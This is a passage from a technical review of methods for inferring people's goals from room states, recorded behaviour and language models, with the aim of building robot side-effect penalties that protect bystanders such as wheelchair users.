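The system trains the inverse dynamics model on recordings of mostly random behaviour. It trains the inverse policy on the actions that a person with the current weights would take. Each update of the weights then has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards for T steps from the observed state, and add up the features along the way.
2. From the past state this reaches, simulate forwards for T steps as a person with the current weights would act, and add up the features again.
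3. Subtract the forward total from the backward total, and move the weights in that direction.

Suppose the current weights wrongly imply that Alice wants the vase broken. The vase is intact in the backward simulations, because they start from the room as the robot found it. In the forward simulations Alice breaks it. The difference lowers the weight on broken vases, and the updates stop once the two directions agree. (The estimate leaves out RLSP's correction for luck, which is zero on average and expensive to compute.)

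Deep RLSP also learns its features. A network encodes each state as 30 numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the state, and those numbers serve as the features. The designer no longer has to think of the step-free door in advance, but the 30 numbers may not track whether the door is clear, because the network keeps whatever helps it rebuild the state, which may not be what people care about. Lindner and colleagues did not expect feature learning to work in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, where a door is a location like any other, so they supplied the hand-written features there.

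With those features, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP did in all the gridworlds Lindner and colleagues tested. In the room with the far-away vase, it learned nothing significant about whether to break vases. They consider this correct, though the vase's owner might still want it intact.

The inverse models were hard to train. Their errors add up with every step, so the main experiments simulated at most 10 steps into the past, and results got worse with up to 30. A room that people have used for years has a much longer history than 10 steps.

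### Scores on simulated robots

For the larger tests, Lindner and colleagues used a physics simulator with three tasks: balancing a pendulum, running as a two-legged "half-cheetah", and moving as a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP those states but not the reward.

They compared it with two simpler methods. AverageFeatures ignores the past and rewards the system for being in states whose features resemble those it observed. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. The table gives average scores over three runs when each method had one example.

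| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

On the forward cheetah task, Deep RLSP scored about a third as much as the policy trained on the true reward. AverageFeatures scored higher than Deep RLSP, but the standard errors were 2,073 and 3,343, so the difference means little. With 10 states, Deep RLSP was slightly ahead, at 6,917 to 6,245. The difference was clearer on the backward task, where AverageFeatures scored about twice as much as Deep RLSP with one state and stayed well ahead with 10 and 50.

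AverageFeatures probably did so well because a snapshot of a running cheetah includes the speeds of its joints. A system that only tries to return to similar states will end up running, even without modeling how the cheetah got there. The running scores are therefore weak evidence that simulating the past is useful.

A room is different because most of what people care about in it doesn't move. A robot rewarded for keeping the room in its present state would protect the dust as much as the vase. In the gridworlds, AverageFeatures did not learn to avoid breaking things, and it inferred from the toy train room that batteries should not be used up.

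The best evidence that simulating the past helps comes from a test in which the cheetah balances on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from a single state, though it sometimes fell over, and AverageFeatures learned nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to closely match a jumping skill. Lindner and colleagues judged both skills by watching videos because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

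These tests on simulated robots all measured how well a system could imitate a skill. They involved no bystanders and nothing the robot could damage, so they don't show whether Deep RLSP would protect anybody. When the researchers fully optimised the rewards that Deep RLSP had inferred for the two skills, the cheetah jumped erratically or fell over, and performed worse than it had under the policies learned during inference. This is discouraging for a side-effect penalty, which needs a value function that assumes somebody pursues the inferred reward competently. If the reward is a good guide only under weak optimisation, the value function may also be wrong.

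### When nobody wanted the room to look like this

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Bob minds the mess. On a free evening, he would leave the room messy with probability 0.1 if he minds and 0.9 if he doesn't. If the robot sees the messy room and assumes Bob had a free evening, it will lower its probability that he minds to 0.1. But if he has no time to tidy on 80% of evenings, the probability should fall only to about 0.46. The robot may not be able to tell from the room which assumption is right.

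Lindner and colleagues assume in their model that one agent produced the state. They acknowledge that in any realistic environment many people act at once and limit what the others can do, and they expect this to require new algorithms.

A system that assumes a single user will misinterpret a compromise. Suppose one workshop user wants the bench at 70 cm, to work sitting down, and another wants it at 90 cm, to work standing up. The bench is slow to adjust, so they leave it at 80 cm. The system will infer a preference for 80 cm, which neither user has. It could then replace the bench with a fixed one at 80 cm and expect no penalty, although neither user could then work at the height they want.

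Control over a room is often unequal too. Suppose ten people share the workshop, and whoever leaves last decides how it looks in the morning. The robot starts with a probability of 0.01 that one of the ten needs the step-free door. As in the earlier example, that person would leave the space in front of it clear with probability 0.99, and anyone else would with probability 0.8. One morning the robot finds timber stacked in front of the door.

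If the robot assumes that a person who needed the door would have been the last to leave, the probability that there is such a person falls to about 0.0005. The robot would then need a penalty weight of about 990 to keep its own crates away from the door. If each of the ten is equally likely to leave last, the probability of finding timber is

- 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.181 if somebody needs the door
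- 0.2 if nobody does

These are nearly the same, so the probability that somebody needs the door falls only to about 0.009, and a weight of 55 is enough.

The same correction also weakens evidence in the person's favour. If the robot finds the space clear on six mornings in a row, the probability rises to 0.035 on the assumption that the person who needs the door always leaves last. When all ten are equally likely to leave last, it rises only to 0.0115. Somebody who rarely decides how a room looks leaves little evidence of what they need, so even a correct model of the room can't raise the probability of their goal much. (The others might keep the door clear for that person's sake, in which case the clear space would be better evidence.)

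If the same one of ten people always locks up, the robot can learn that person's wishes quite accurately. But a system that assumes a single user will then apply those wishes to all ten people.

### How people interpret physical traces

People make inferences of this kind every day, and Lopez-Brau and colleagues measured how well they do it. They showed 40 adults 23 drawings of rooms, each with three possible goals, up to three doors and a pile of cookie crumbs. The participants judged which door somebody had come in by and which goal they were heading for. The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian model that sums over possible paths, much as RLSP sums over histories:

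p(door, goal | scene) ∝ p(door, goal) · Σ p(scene | path) · p(path | door, goal)

The term p(scene | path) is the probability that somebody on a given path would have dropped crumbs at that spot. The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' at 0.94. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as how far the crumbs were from each goal, reached 0.49.

In another experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The share of drawings that ended at each goal was close to the probability that participants in the first experiment had assigned to that goal, with a correlation of 0.89 across goals and doors. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people use a whole distribution over what might have happened. RLSP and Deep RLSP discard this information when they return a single set of weights.

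The participants had an easier task than a robot would, because the instructions told them that the person was equally likely to have entered by any of the doors and meant to go straight to one of the three goals. The experiments therefore show how people use evidence about a short list of goals, but not whether they would think of an unusual one.

In a third experiment, 40 participants saw drawings of rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. Their answers correlated with the model's at 0.76. They differed most from the model when the evidence favoured one answer without settling it. Those cases required comparing one person's possible paths precisely with two people's. A robot would have to make a similar judgement before it could tell whose preferences a room reflects. RLSP skips this step by assuming one person.

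People also take shortcuts. In *Traces of Our Past*, a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note that people may call somebody "disorganized" after seeing a messy room, apparently without working out what that person did.

They also describe objects that people leave as messages, such as a small item that marks a seat as taken but doesn't physically stop anyone from sitting down. In the workshop, a traffic cone in front of the step-free door could be a request to keep the space clear. A robot that considers only the physical effects of objects might treat the cone itself as an obstruction and move it.

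Complaints are another source of evidence. In *Who went fishing?* (2021), Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg told participants how much each member of a badly coordinated group was blamed, and asked them to infer what the members had done and what they were capable of. In *Inference from social evaluation* (2025), Davis, Allen and colleagues found across three experiments that people draw systematic conclusions from praise and blame, including about social roles. Evidence like this could help somebody who has little control over a room, such as a wheelchair user who never locks up but can still leave an angry note about the timber.

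### Later work on rooms and code

Deep RLSP has no obvious direct successor. Recent systems infer preferences from how people arrange rooms and write code, but they mostly look for patterns in the finished room or code rather than simulating the behaviour that produced it.

Inference is difficult partly because the same arrangement can have several causes. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange objects in simulated kitchens and living rooms and then rate four reasons for their choices: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach, belongs with the things around it, and is where other people would expect to find it. A planner that used participants' own ratings as weights produced arrangements close to theirs.

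A robot that sees only the finished kitchen doesn't have those ratings. If the mugs are by the kettle because the owner can't reach the cupboard, moving them does more harm than if the owner put them there because guests would look there. The last of the four reasons also means that people arrange things partly for others, so even a room that one person arranged may reflect other people's wishes too.

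A single arrangement is also a poor guide to what its owner will do next. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected six arrangements from each of 72 people and tested how well models predicted where a person would put further objects. The best model used both the person's earlier arrangements and the current one, and it placed 59% of objects correctly. A model that used only the current scene placed 37% correctly. The better model also used GPT-4, so the extra arrangements don't explain the whole gap. Another GPT-4 system, which used one earlier arrangement and ignored the current scene, placed 44% correctly.

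Stray objects misled the best model, such as, in the researchers' example, a coffee mug accidentally left in the fridge. They plan to make the model ignore such outliers. This is sensible for predicting where the milk goes but risky for protecting bystanders, because a box of insulin in a shared fridge is also an outlier, and it may be the only sign of the resident who needs it.

Code repositories have the same problem on a larger scale, since many people may have written the files over many years. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents use existing code in *Precedent or Intent?*. Each task allowed two ways of writing the same feature, and without relevant examples all the agents preferred the same one. When the existing code consistently used the other, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials, partly because their instructions told them to follow existing conventions. Code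 rarely records why somebody wrote it a certain way, so the agents could not have known whether a choice reflected a real requirement or a programmer's habit.

The location of the examples mattered more than their number. Agents adopted a style in 96% of trials when three examples of it were in files for the same part of the program, but in only 4% when the three were in files for a similar part. An agent that works like this gives most weight to the preferences of whoever wrote the nearest files, however many people prefer something else. Agents followed a written rule over the existing code in 59 of 60 trials, but a bystander may have no way to add one.

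*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that more carefully assesses what a pattern is evidence of. RepoNorm proposes an unwritten rule, looks for code that supports or contradicts it, and records when the rule applies. In one project, it first proposes that all functions that reduce a list to a single value treat an empty list in the same way. Five do but two don't, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to functions that pick out an element of the list. It also doesn't count two of the five as independent support, because they share underlying code.

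In a sample of the rules RepoNorm produced, 86% were correct. With its guidance, one coding model's compliance with requirements such as updating the changelog rose from 34% to 49%.

Both precautions would be useful in a shared workshop. Ten benches at the same height are weak evidence of what ten people want if one person ordered them all. A robot is more likely to leave a single lower bench alone if it treats the bench as an exception with its own conditions than if it discards it as noise. But RepoNorm looks for a project's conventions, and a person's needs may never become a convention if that person had no say in how the project was run.

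## Learning goals from recorded human behaviour

Many shared places keep records of what people do, such as camera footage or a log of who switched on which machine. A robot with such a record can infer people's goals using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), without simulating the past.

However, IRL normally explains the behaviour of the people in the record. A side-effect penalty needs probabilities for what the next visitor will want, and that visitor may not appear in the record.

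### From a record to a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat every recorded action as evidence about the person's reward function R. If the record O shows that the person took action a₁ in state s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on, then

P(R | O) ∝ P(R) · Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), where P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(κ · Q*(s, a, R))

Here κ is the rationality coefficient, and Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the person's way of acting stays the same over time and doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is pursuing the reward and not exploring. A first-time visitor who tries out every machine breaks both assumptions.

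The prior P(R) covers a separate reward for every state. A designer who knows nothing about the person's goals can make it uniform between a lowest and a highest reward. If most states probably don't matter to the person, a bell curve centred on zero is better. If the person is probably heading for a few particular places, the prior can favour rewards near the two extremes.

Ramachandran and Amir sample from the result with a random walk through possible reward functions, much like the one Shah and colleagues tried for RLSP. Working out the best behaviour for each new reward function takes the most computation, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, stores the best policy for the current reward function and recalculates it only when a change makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a newer sampler, ValueWalk, and compares it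 with PolicyWalk on several control tasks.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method in random simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. It recovered rewards closer to the true ones than an earlier IRL algorithm did. In a world with 16 states, they also compared their sampled reward functions with those that had produced the same behaviour, and the two looked very similar. This second test is more relevant to a penalty, because a penalty depends on the whole distribution being right.

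A robot that only has to imitate somebody doesn't need the whole distribution over rewards, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that it does best, on average, by planning for the mean of the sampled rewards. The losses-only penalty can't use the mean this way, since it needs the separate samples. The mean can also be a misleading description of the person. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the best policy for the mean may contradict what the person did.

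*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced maximum causal entropy IRL. The method looks for a policy that visits states with each feature as often, on average, as the recorded person did. Many policies meet this condition, so the method takes the one that is otherwise as random as possible. It is called "causal" because people can't base a decision on chance events that haven't happened yet.

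The resulting policy is essentially RLSP's model of Alice, and the method fits its weights in a similar way. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on five recordings of a simulated helicopter that hovered imperfectly. A controller that optimised the learned costs did at least as well on the true costs as the recorded flights.

Like RLSP, maximum causal entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Suppose a workshop user sweeps up the sawdust on 7 of 10 evenings, and nothing else about the choice matters to them. The best single estimate of how much they prefer a swept floor is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A Bayesian method that starts with all weights equally likely also shows that they probably prefer it swept, but leaves a probability of about 9% that they would rather keep the sawdust. The single estimate leaves out this possibility. If keeping the sawdust were as easy for the robot as keeping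 the step-free door clear, and losing it did as much harm as blocking the door, a 9% chance would be enough reason to protect it.

### From recorded people to the next visitor

Suppose one visitor in ten uses a wheelchair and always enters by the step-free door, while the others always take the steps, which are quicker. If IRL fits one reward function to everyone, it will model all visitors as preferring the steps but taking the wrong door 10% of the time. Under that reward function, the best route stays open when the robot blocks the step-free door, so the optimal value does not fall. A prior that separated the two groups would give an expected penalty of 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.5 the robot loses by keeping the door clear, so the robot would do so.

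*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger when systems learn from people's comparisons of two options. A single estimated reward may suit nobody, under-represent minorities, or treat their choices as noise.

The robot can separate the groups only if it knows which visits belong to the same person. If each visitor appears only once, a population in which one person in ten always uses the step-free door looks exactly like one in which everybody uses it a tenth of the time. With three linked visits per person, the shared reward function predicts that one person in a thousand will use the door all three times, but in the first population one in ten does.

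**Clustering** sorts the recorded people into groups, each with its own reward function. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) builds on a method by Babes and colleagues that uses expectation-maximisation, which works as follows:

1. Guess a reward function for each group and the share of people who belong to it.
2. For each person, calculate the probability that they belong to each group, given what they did.
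3. Refit each group's reward function, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to it, and update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the current guess is that 90% of people use the step-free door on 5% of their visits, and the other 10% use it on 95%. Someone who used it on all three of their visits then has a more than 99% probability of belonging to the smaller group, while someone who used it on one visit out of three has a probability below 1%. Once the estimated shares of the two groups stop changing, a designer can use them as the goal prior for an unknown visitor.

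People may also want different things at different times. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models a person as switching between a fixed number of reward functions, with some probability of each switch.

A designer who fixes the number of groups in advance may allow too few, which would merge unusual people with others. Both *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore discuss models that infer the number from the data. A common choice is the Dirichlet process, under which the next person joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with probability c/(n + c), where n is the number of people so far and c is a constant the designer chooses. With c = 1, the probability of a new group is about 0.048 after 20 people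 and 0.01 after 100. The model divides this probability among all the goals a new group might have, so the step-free door would get only a fraction of it.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues try to keep minorities' goals without estimating the size of any group. Their method starts with many candidate reward functions and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first preference, then those that also agree with the second, and so on until one is left, skipping any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. The method repeats this with new random orders, making small random changes to the survivors between rounds. If a minority supplied 5% of the preferences, one of theirs comes first in about 5% of the orders, so a candidate that suits them has a good chance of surviving. This produces a varied set of reward functions, but calculating a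 penalty would still require a probability for each.

**Hierarchical models** assume that each person's reward function comes from an unknown population distribution. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf estimate the reward functions and the distribution together. Their simplest algorithm draws a possible population at random, then draws a reward function and a level of rationality from it for each recorded person. It weights each population by how well these draws explain everyone's behaviour. The weighted populations give a distribution over what someone outside the record might want, which is what a side-effect penalty needs.

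Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested this on 20 simulated tasks with different rewards and one 50-step demonstration of each. Policies based on the hierarchical model lost less reward than those from a model that assumed one reward function for all tasks. As they added demonstrations, the hierarchical model's advantage grew, and the shared-reward model slowly got worse. They report these results in charts and give no exact figures in the text. The simulated rewards came from a hierarchical distribution like the one their method assumes, which real populations may not follow.

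The assumed distribution of habits across a population strongly affects predictions about unusual people. Suppose 10% of all visits are through the step-free door, and a new visitor has used it on both visits so far. If the designer assumes that most people use it now and then (a Beta(1, 9) distribution), the predicted probability that this visitor will use it next time is only 0.25. If the designer assumes that most people use it either always or never (Beta(0.1, 0.9)), the probability is 0.70. Both distributions have the same mean, but under the first, the model treats a person who always needs the step-free door as an occasional user who happened to choose it twice.

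**Meta-learning** trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) look for good starting weights for a reward function. From these weights, a few steps of ordinary IRL on a few demonstrations of a task should produce a reward function that predicts further demonstrations of that task. They compare the starting weights to the centre of a bell-curve prior, though the comparison is only rough for neural networks.

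The system trained on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often an agent succeeded when it followed the reward function the system inferred.

| New task | IRL from scratch | Learned prior before any demonstrations | Learned prior after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object, familiar houses | 42.4% | 6.0% | 52.3% |
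| Go to a place, familiar houses | 87.9% | 35.3% | 90.7% |
| Move an object, new houses | 48.1% | 4.3% | 56.3% |
| Go to a place, new houses | 89.9% | 34.6% | 91.0% |

(Xu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 77.3% in familiar houses, against 65.4% from scratch. The first figure seems too high, since the mix of tasks implied by the other methods' totals would make it about 72%.)

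The learned prior helped most on the harder tasks, which required moving objects. It was nearly useless without demonstrations, though, and a bystander who has never been recorded provides none. The prior is a good starting point for learning a particular person's goals, but it doesn't provide a list of goals people might have. Xu and colleagues also tried training one reward function to do well on average across all the tasks and then adapting it, which did worse than starting from scratch.

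*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) may be more useful for designing a penalty. Its system learns from unlabelled demonstrations of different tasks and uses a hidden variable to represent how the tasks differ. Different values of that variable could serve as candidate goals for a bystander nobody has observed.

### When the same behaviour fits several rewards

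Ramachandran and Amir illustrate a basic limit of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a world of four states. An agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves by chance to one of two others or back to the same state. It would behave this way whether it liked that state or either of the other two, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which one it likes.

In the workshop, a visitor might walk to the corner by the window every morning for the daylight, the power socket or the cupboard of tools. If the robot gives each explanation a probability of 1/3, an action that spoils any one of them carries an expected penalty of 10/3, and the robot will usually avoid all three harms. A method that returns only the most likely explanation leaves the other two possible goals unprotected. Watching for another month won't help the robot tell the explanations apart if nothing in the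 corner changes, and it would learn more from one morning after somebody had moved the cupboard.

As with RLSP, a robot can't tell from behaviour whether somebody has strong preferences or simply chooses carefully. Suppose a visitor would lose 1 unit if the robot blocked the door, but poor eyesight makes their choices five times less consistent than the robot assumes. The robot will estimate their loss at 0.2, which raises the protection threshold for the door from 0.05 to 0.5 / (10 × 0.2) = 0.25. People who find it harder to act on their wishes therefore get less protection.

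### Wrong models of human error

Every IRL method includes some model of how people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't show which model is right. What a person does depends both on their reward function and on their planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward function into actions, and an observer sees only the actions. If a workshop user clamps the birdhouse's joint every evening, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

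- The user wants to finish the birdhouse and chooses well.
- The user wants to ruin it and always chooses the worst way of doing so.
- The user doesn't care about it and clamps the joint out of habit.

The penalty protects the birdhouse only under the first explanation. More recordings can't determine which explanation is correct, because all three can predict the same actions in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost no complexity to the description, and a list of habits with no goal may be simpler than the true explanation.

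Everyone would dismiss the second explanation, but only because they already know something about people. The argument shows that this knowledge has to come from outside the recordings, but reasonable assumptions could still work. In practice, we need to know how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

Skalse and Abate study this question mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and conclude that very small errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One possible error is assuming the wrong discount factor. Suppose a user is equally happy to take a reward of 1 today or to work on a birdhouse that they will enjoy in 20 days. If their daily discount factor is 0.9, the finished birdhouse must be worth about 8.2 to them. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer a value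 of 2.8, roughly a third of the true figure.

One response is to model people's mistakes explicitly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their tendency to give in to temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

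In Evans and colleagues' main example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A standard model infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and was trying to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed.

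This is modest support. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and even if most agreed with the model, both could be wrong about the diner. Evans and colleagues want better standards than human judgement for testing such models. Their method doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because they supply the missing assumptions by listing in advance which mistakes people can make.

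Still, even a rough allowance for such mistakes can keep a goal's probability from falling almost to zero. If the workshop user sweeps the floor on three evenings instead of clamping the joint, the simple model lowers the probability of the birdhouse goal from 0.01 to about 0.000025. If the robot instead assumes that half of the people who want the birdhouse put off working on it, and so sweep as often as everybody else, the probability falls only to 0.005, and further evenings of sweeping hardly lower it.

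People also plan in larger chunks than single actions. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that modelling this kept inferences accurate in a simple example where standard Bayesian IRL failed. It also greatly improved predictions of players' goals in Wikispeedia, a game in which people follow links from one Wikipedia article to another.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) also inferred goals and beliefs together in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*. They analysed how 206 people played a treasure hunt in which players could pay to watch someone better informed. Their model starts with a prior over the other player's goal, updates it after every move, and keeps watching only while the expected value of the information exceeds the cost. The number of moves the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. This suggests that people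 consider others' goals when deciding whether to watch, but the correlation doesn't measure how often people inferred the right goal.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that predicts behaviour without making assumptions about goals. ROTE has a language model write short programs that could explain what somebody has done, such as a routine for carrying toys to chairs, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate how likely each one is. The paper reports predictions up to 50% more accurate than those of competing methods and, in a test on human players, about as accurate as people's predictions.

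Predicting people's behaviour accurately isn't enough to determine what a side-effect penalty should protect. A program may predict that a visitor will use the step-free door every morning, but it has no value function for estimating how much the visitor loses when the robot blocks that door. The robot could perhaps check which routines its actions would interrupt, but it still couldn't distinguish a visitor who needs the door from one who uses it because they park nearby.

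### People whom the recordings leave out

Suppose the robot has recordings of 20 visits to the workshop, and nobody used the step-free door in any of them. Assume that anyone who needs the door uses it whenever they visit. If a share p of all visits needs the door, the probability that 20 randomly chosen visits include none of these is

(1 − p)²⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.139. The robot's 95% upper bound on the share of visits that need the door is therefore 13.9%, nearly three times the protection threshold of 5%. To bring the bound below the threshold, the robot would need to observe 59 visits, none of which needed the door. If a wheelchair user would lose 10 units, the threshold is 0.5% and the robot would need 598 such visits.

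The goal prior needs a single probability, however, and the recordings don't determine it. The observed frequency is zero, so a robot that uses it would block the door after the first visit. If the robot starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, its estimate after n visits without anyone using the door is 1/(n + 2). That is about 0.045 after 20 visits, slightly too low to protect the door. Using the upper bound of 0.139 would keep the door clear, but the penalty formula uses an expected probability, so a designer who enters the bound is deliberately overestimating how likely someone is to need the door.

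The calculation also assumes that the visits are independent. If four people made all 20 visits, the robot has a sample of only four, and up to 53% of potential visitors could need the door.

More recordings help only if they include people like the bystanders whose goals are being inferred. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the other ways of building a goal prior need a similar assumption about people. For example, a camera that runs only on weekdays can't show what a weekend group needs, however long it runs.

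Designers can correct for underrepresented groups if they know which groups those are. Suppose one recorded visitor in 50 uses a wheelchair, but the membership list shows that three members in 50 do. Giving wheelchair users three times the weight raises the door's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, just enough to protect it. This correction doesn't work if no wheelchair users appear in the recordings, because the robot has no data from them to reweight.

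The robot's own behaviour can also change who appears in the recordings. If it decides that nobody needs the step-free door and stacks its crates there, a wheelchair user who comes to the workshop has to turn back. Later recordings then show only people who came up the steps, and the robot becomes more confident that it was right to block the door.

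## Using language models to propose and weight goals

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A designer could ask one who may want to use the workshop and why, even if the robot has no recordings of those people. For example, a camera can't record a wheelchair user who never got in, but people have written a lot about what wheelchair users need from a building, and the model can draw on that writing.

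The model can do three different jobs:

- list the people who may be affected and what each of them may want
- give each of those goals a prior probability
- estimate how likely an observed action would be if the person had a given goal

In Bayes' rule, these are the list of goals g, the prior P(g) and the likelihood P(x | g).

Mistakes in the three jobs affect bystanders differently. If the model leaves a goal off the list, that goal gets no protection, whatever the robot later observes. If it gives a goal too low a prior, enough evidence can still correct the mistake. A wrong likelihood distorts every update, so the error can grow with each observation.

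Suppose the model gives the wheelchair goal a prior of 0.02, and the space in front of the step-free door stays clear for six evenings. With the likelihoods used earlier, 0.99 for a wheelchair user and 0.8 for anyone else, the goal's probability rises to 0.068, and the robot keeps the door clear. If the model instead estimates 0.9 for anyone else, the probability rises only to 0.035, and the robot blocks the door.

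### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, gave all three jobs to a language model and left the arithmetic to Bayes' rule. Their system, LAIP, works like this:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants and gives each one a prior probability.
2. It receives a description of the person's situation, including what they can and can't see. For each hypothesis, it reasons about what the person would do and gives a probability for every possible action.
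3. Once the person has acted, ordinary code uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for the next action.

In the first test, a person chooses between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. They can see from the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, but they walk towards the other two, then turn back and eat Chinese food. In one version, the Japanese restaurant is closed, which the person can discover only on the way, so they probably like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. In the other version, the Japanese restaurant is open, so turning back suggests a weak or inconsistent preference.

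GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses, and in the main results each started with a probability of 5%. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP raised the probability of "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" to 48.4%. When Gelpí and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for the probabilities, it gave that hypothesis 1.2%. Two general methods for making a model reason in steps increased the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, because the person ended up eating it. When the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP gave the hypothesis only 0.3%.

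A system that infers goals only from people's final choices would misjudge many bystanders. If a wheelchair user finds the step-free door blocked and gets two friends to carry them up the steps, the system would infer that they prefer the steps.

LAIP also did well on a benchmark of 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment for objects. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 67.5% of the questions about the person's goal, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Its accuracy was lowest, at 46.6%, on questions where the person had a false belief. An older system that combined a smaller language model with a planner reached 68.0% on those questions.

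### Who should do the arithmetic

In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues had language models compute the final probabilities as well. They tested seven models on ten routes through the same building and compared the answers with those of an exact Bayesian model. The table shows the correlations.

| Language model | LAIP with Bayes' rule | LAIP, language model computes the result | All steps in one prompt | Direct question |
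|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.971 | 0.796 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.611 | −0.099 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.742 | 0.521 | 0.127 | −0.099 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.680 | −0.056 | not run | not run |
| Mixtral | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.620 | −0.019 | 0.171 | −0.151 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.546 | 0.299 | 0.043 | −0.110 |

GPT-4o did the arithmetic at least as well as the formula, but for GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 the correlation disappeared. These models are old, and current ones can multiply twenty pairs of numbers. But even GPT-4o did badly when asked only for the answer. Telling it to go through LAIP's steps in a single prompt raised the correlation from 0.219 to 0.796, which was most of the improvement. Asking about each hypothesis separately added the rest.

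The exact model is only a standard of comparison, because it assumes the person nearly always takes the most efficient route to their favorite restaurant. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for this task.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. In its system, LIRAS, the language model translates a description of a situation into a formal model of the environment and a list of possible goals. The goals start with a uniform prior, and a planner calculates the likelihoods, assuming people are Boltzmann-rational. When the language model instead drew the final conclusions from the same formal model, its answers matched human judgements significantly less well.

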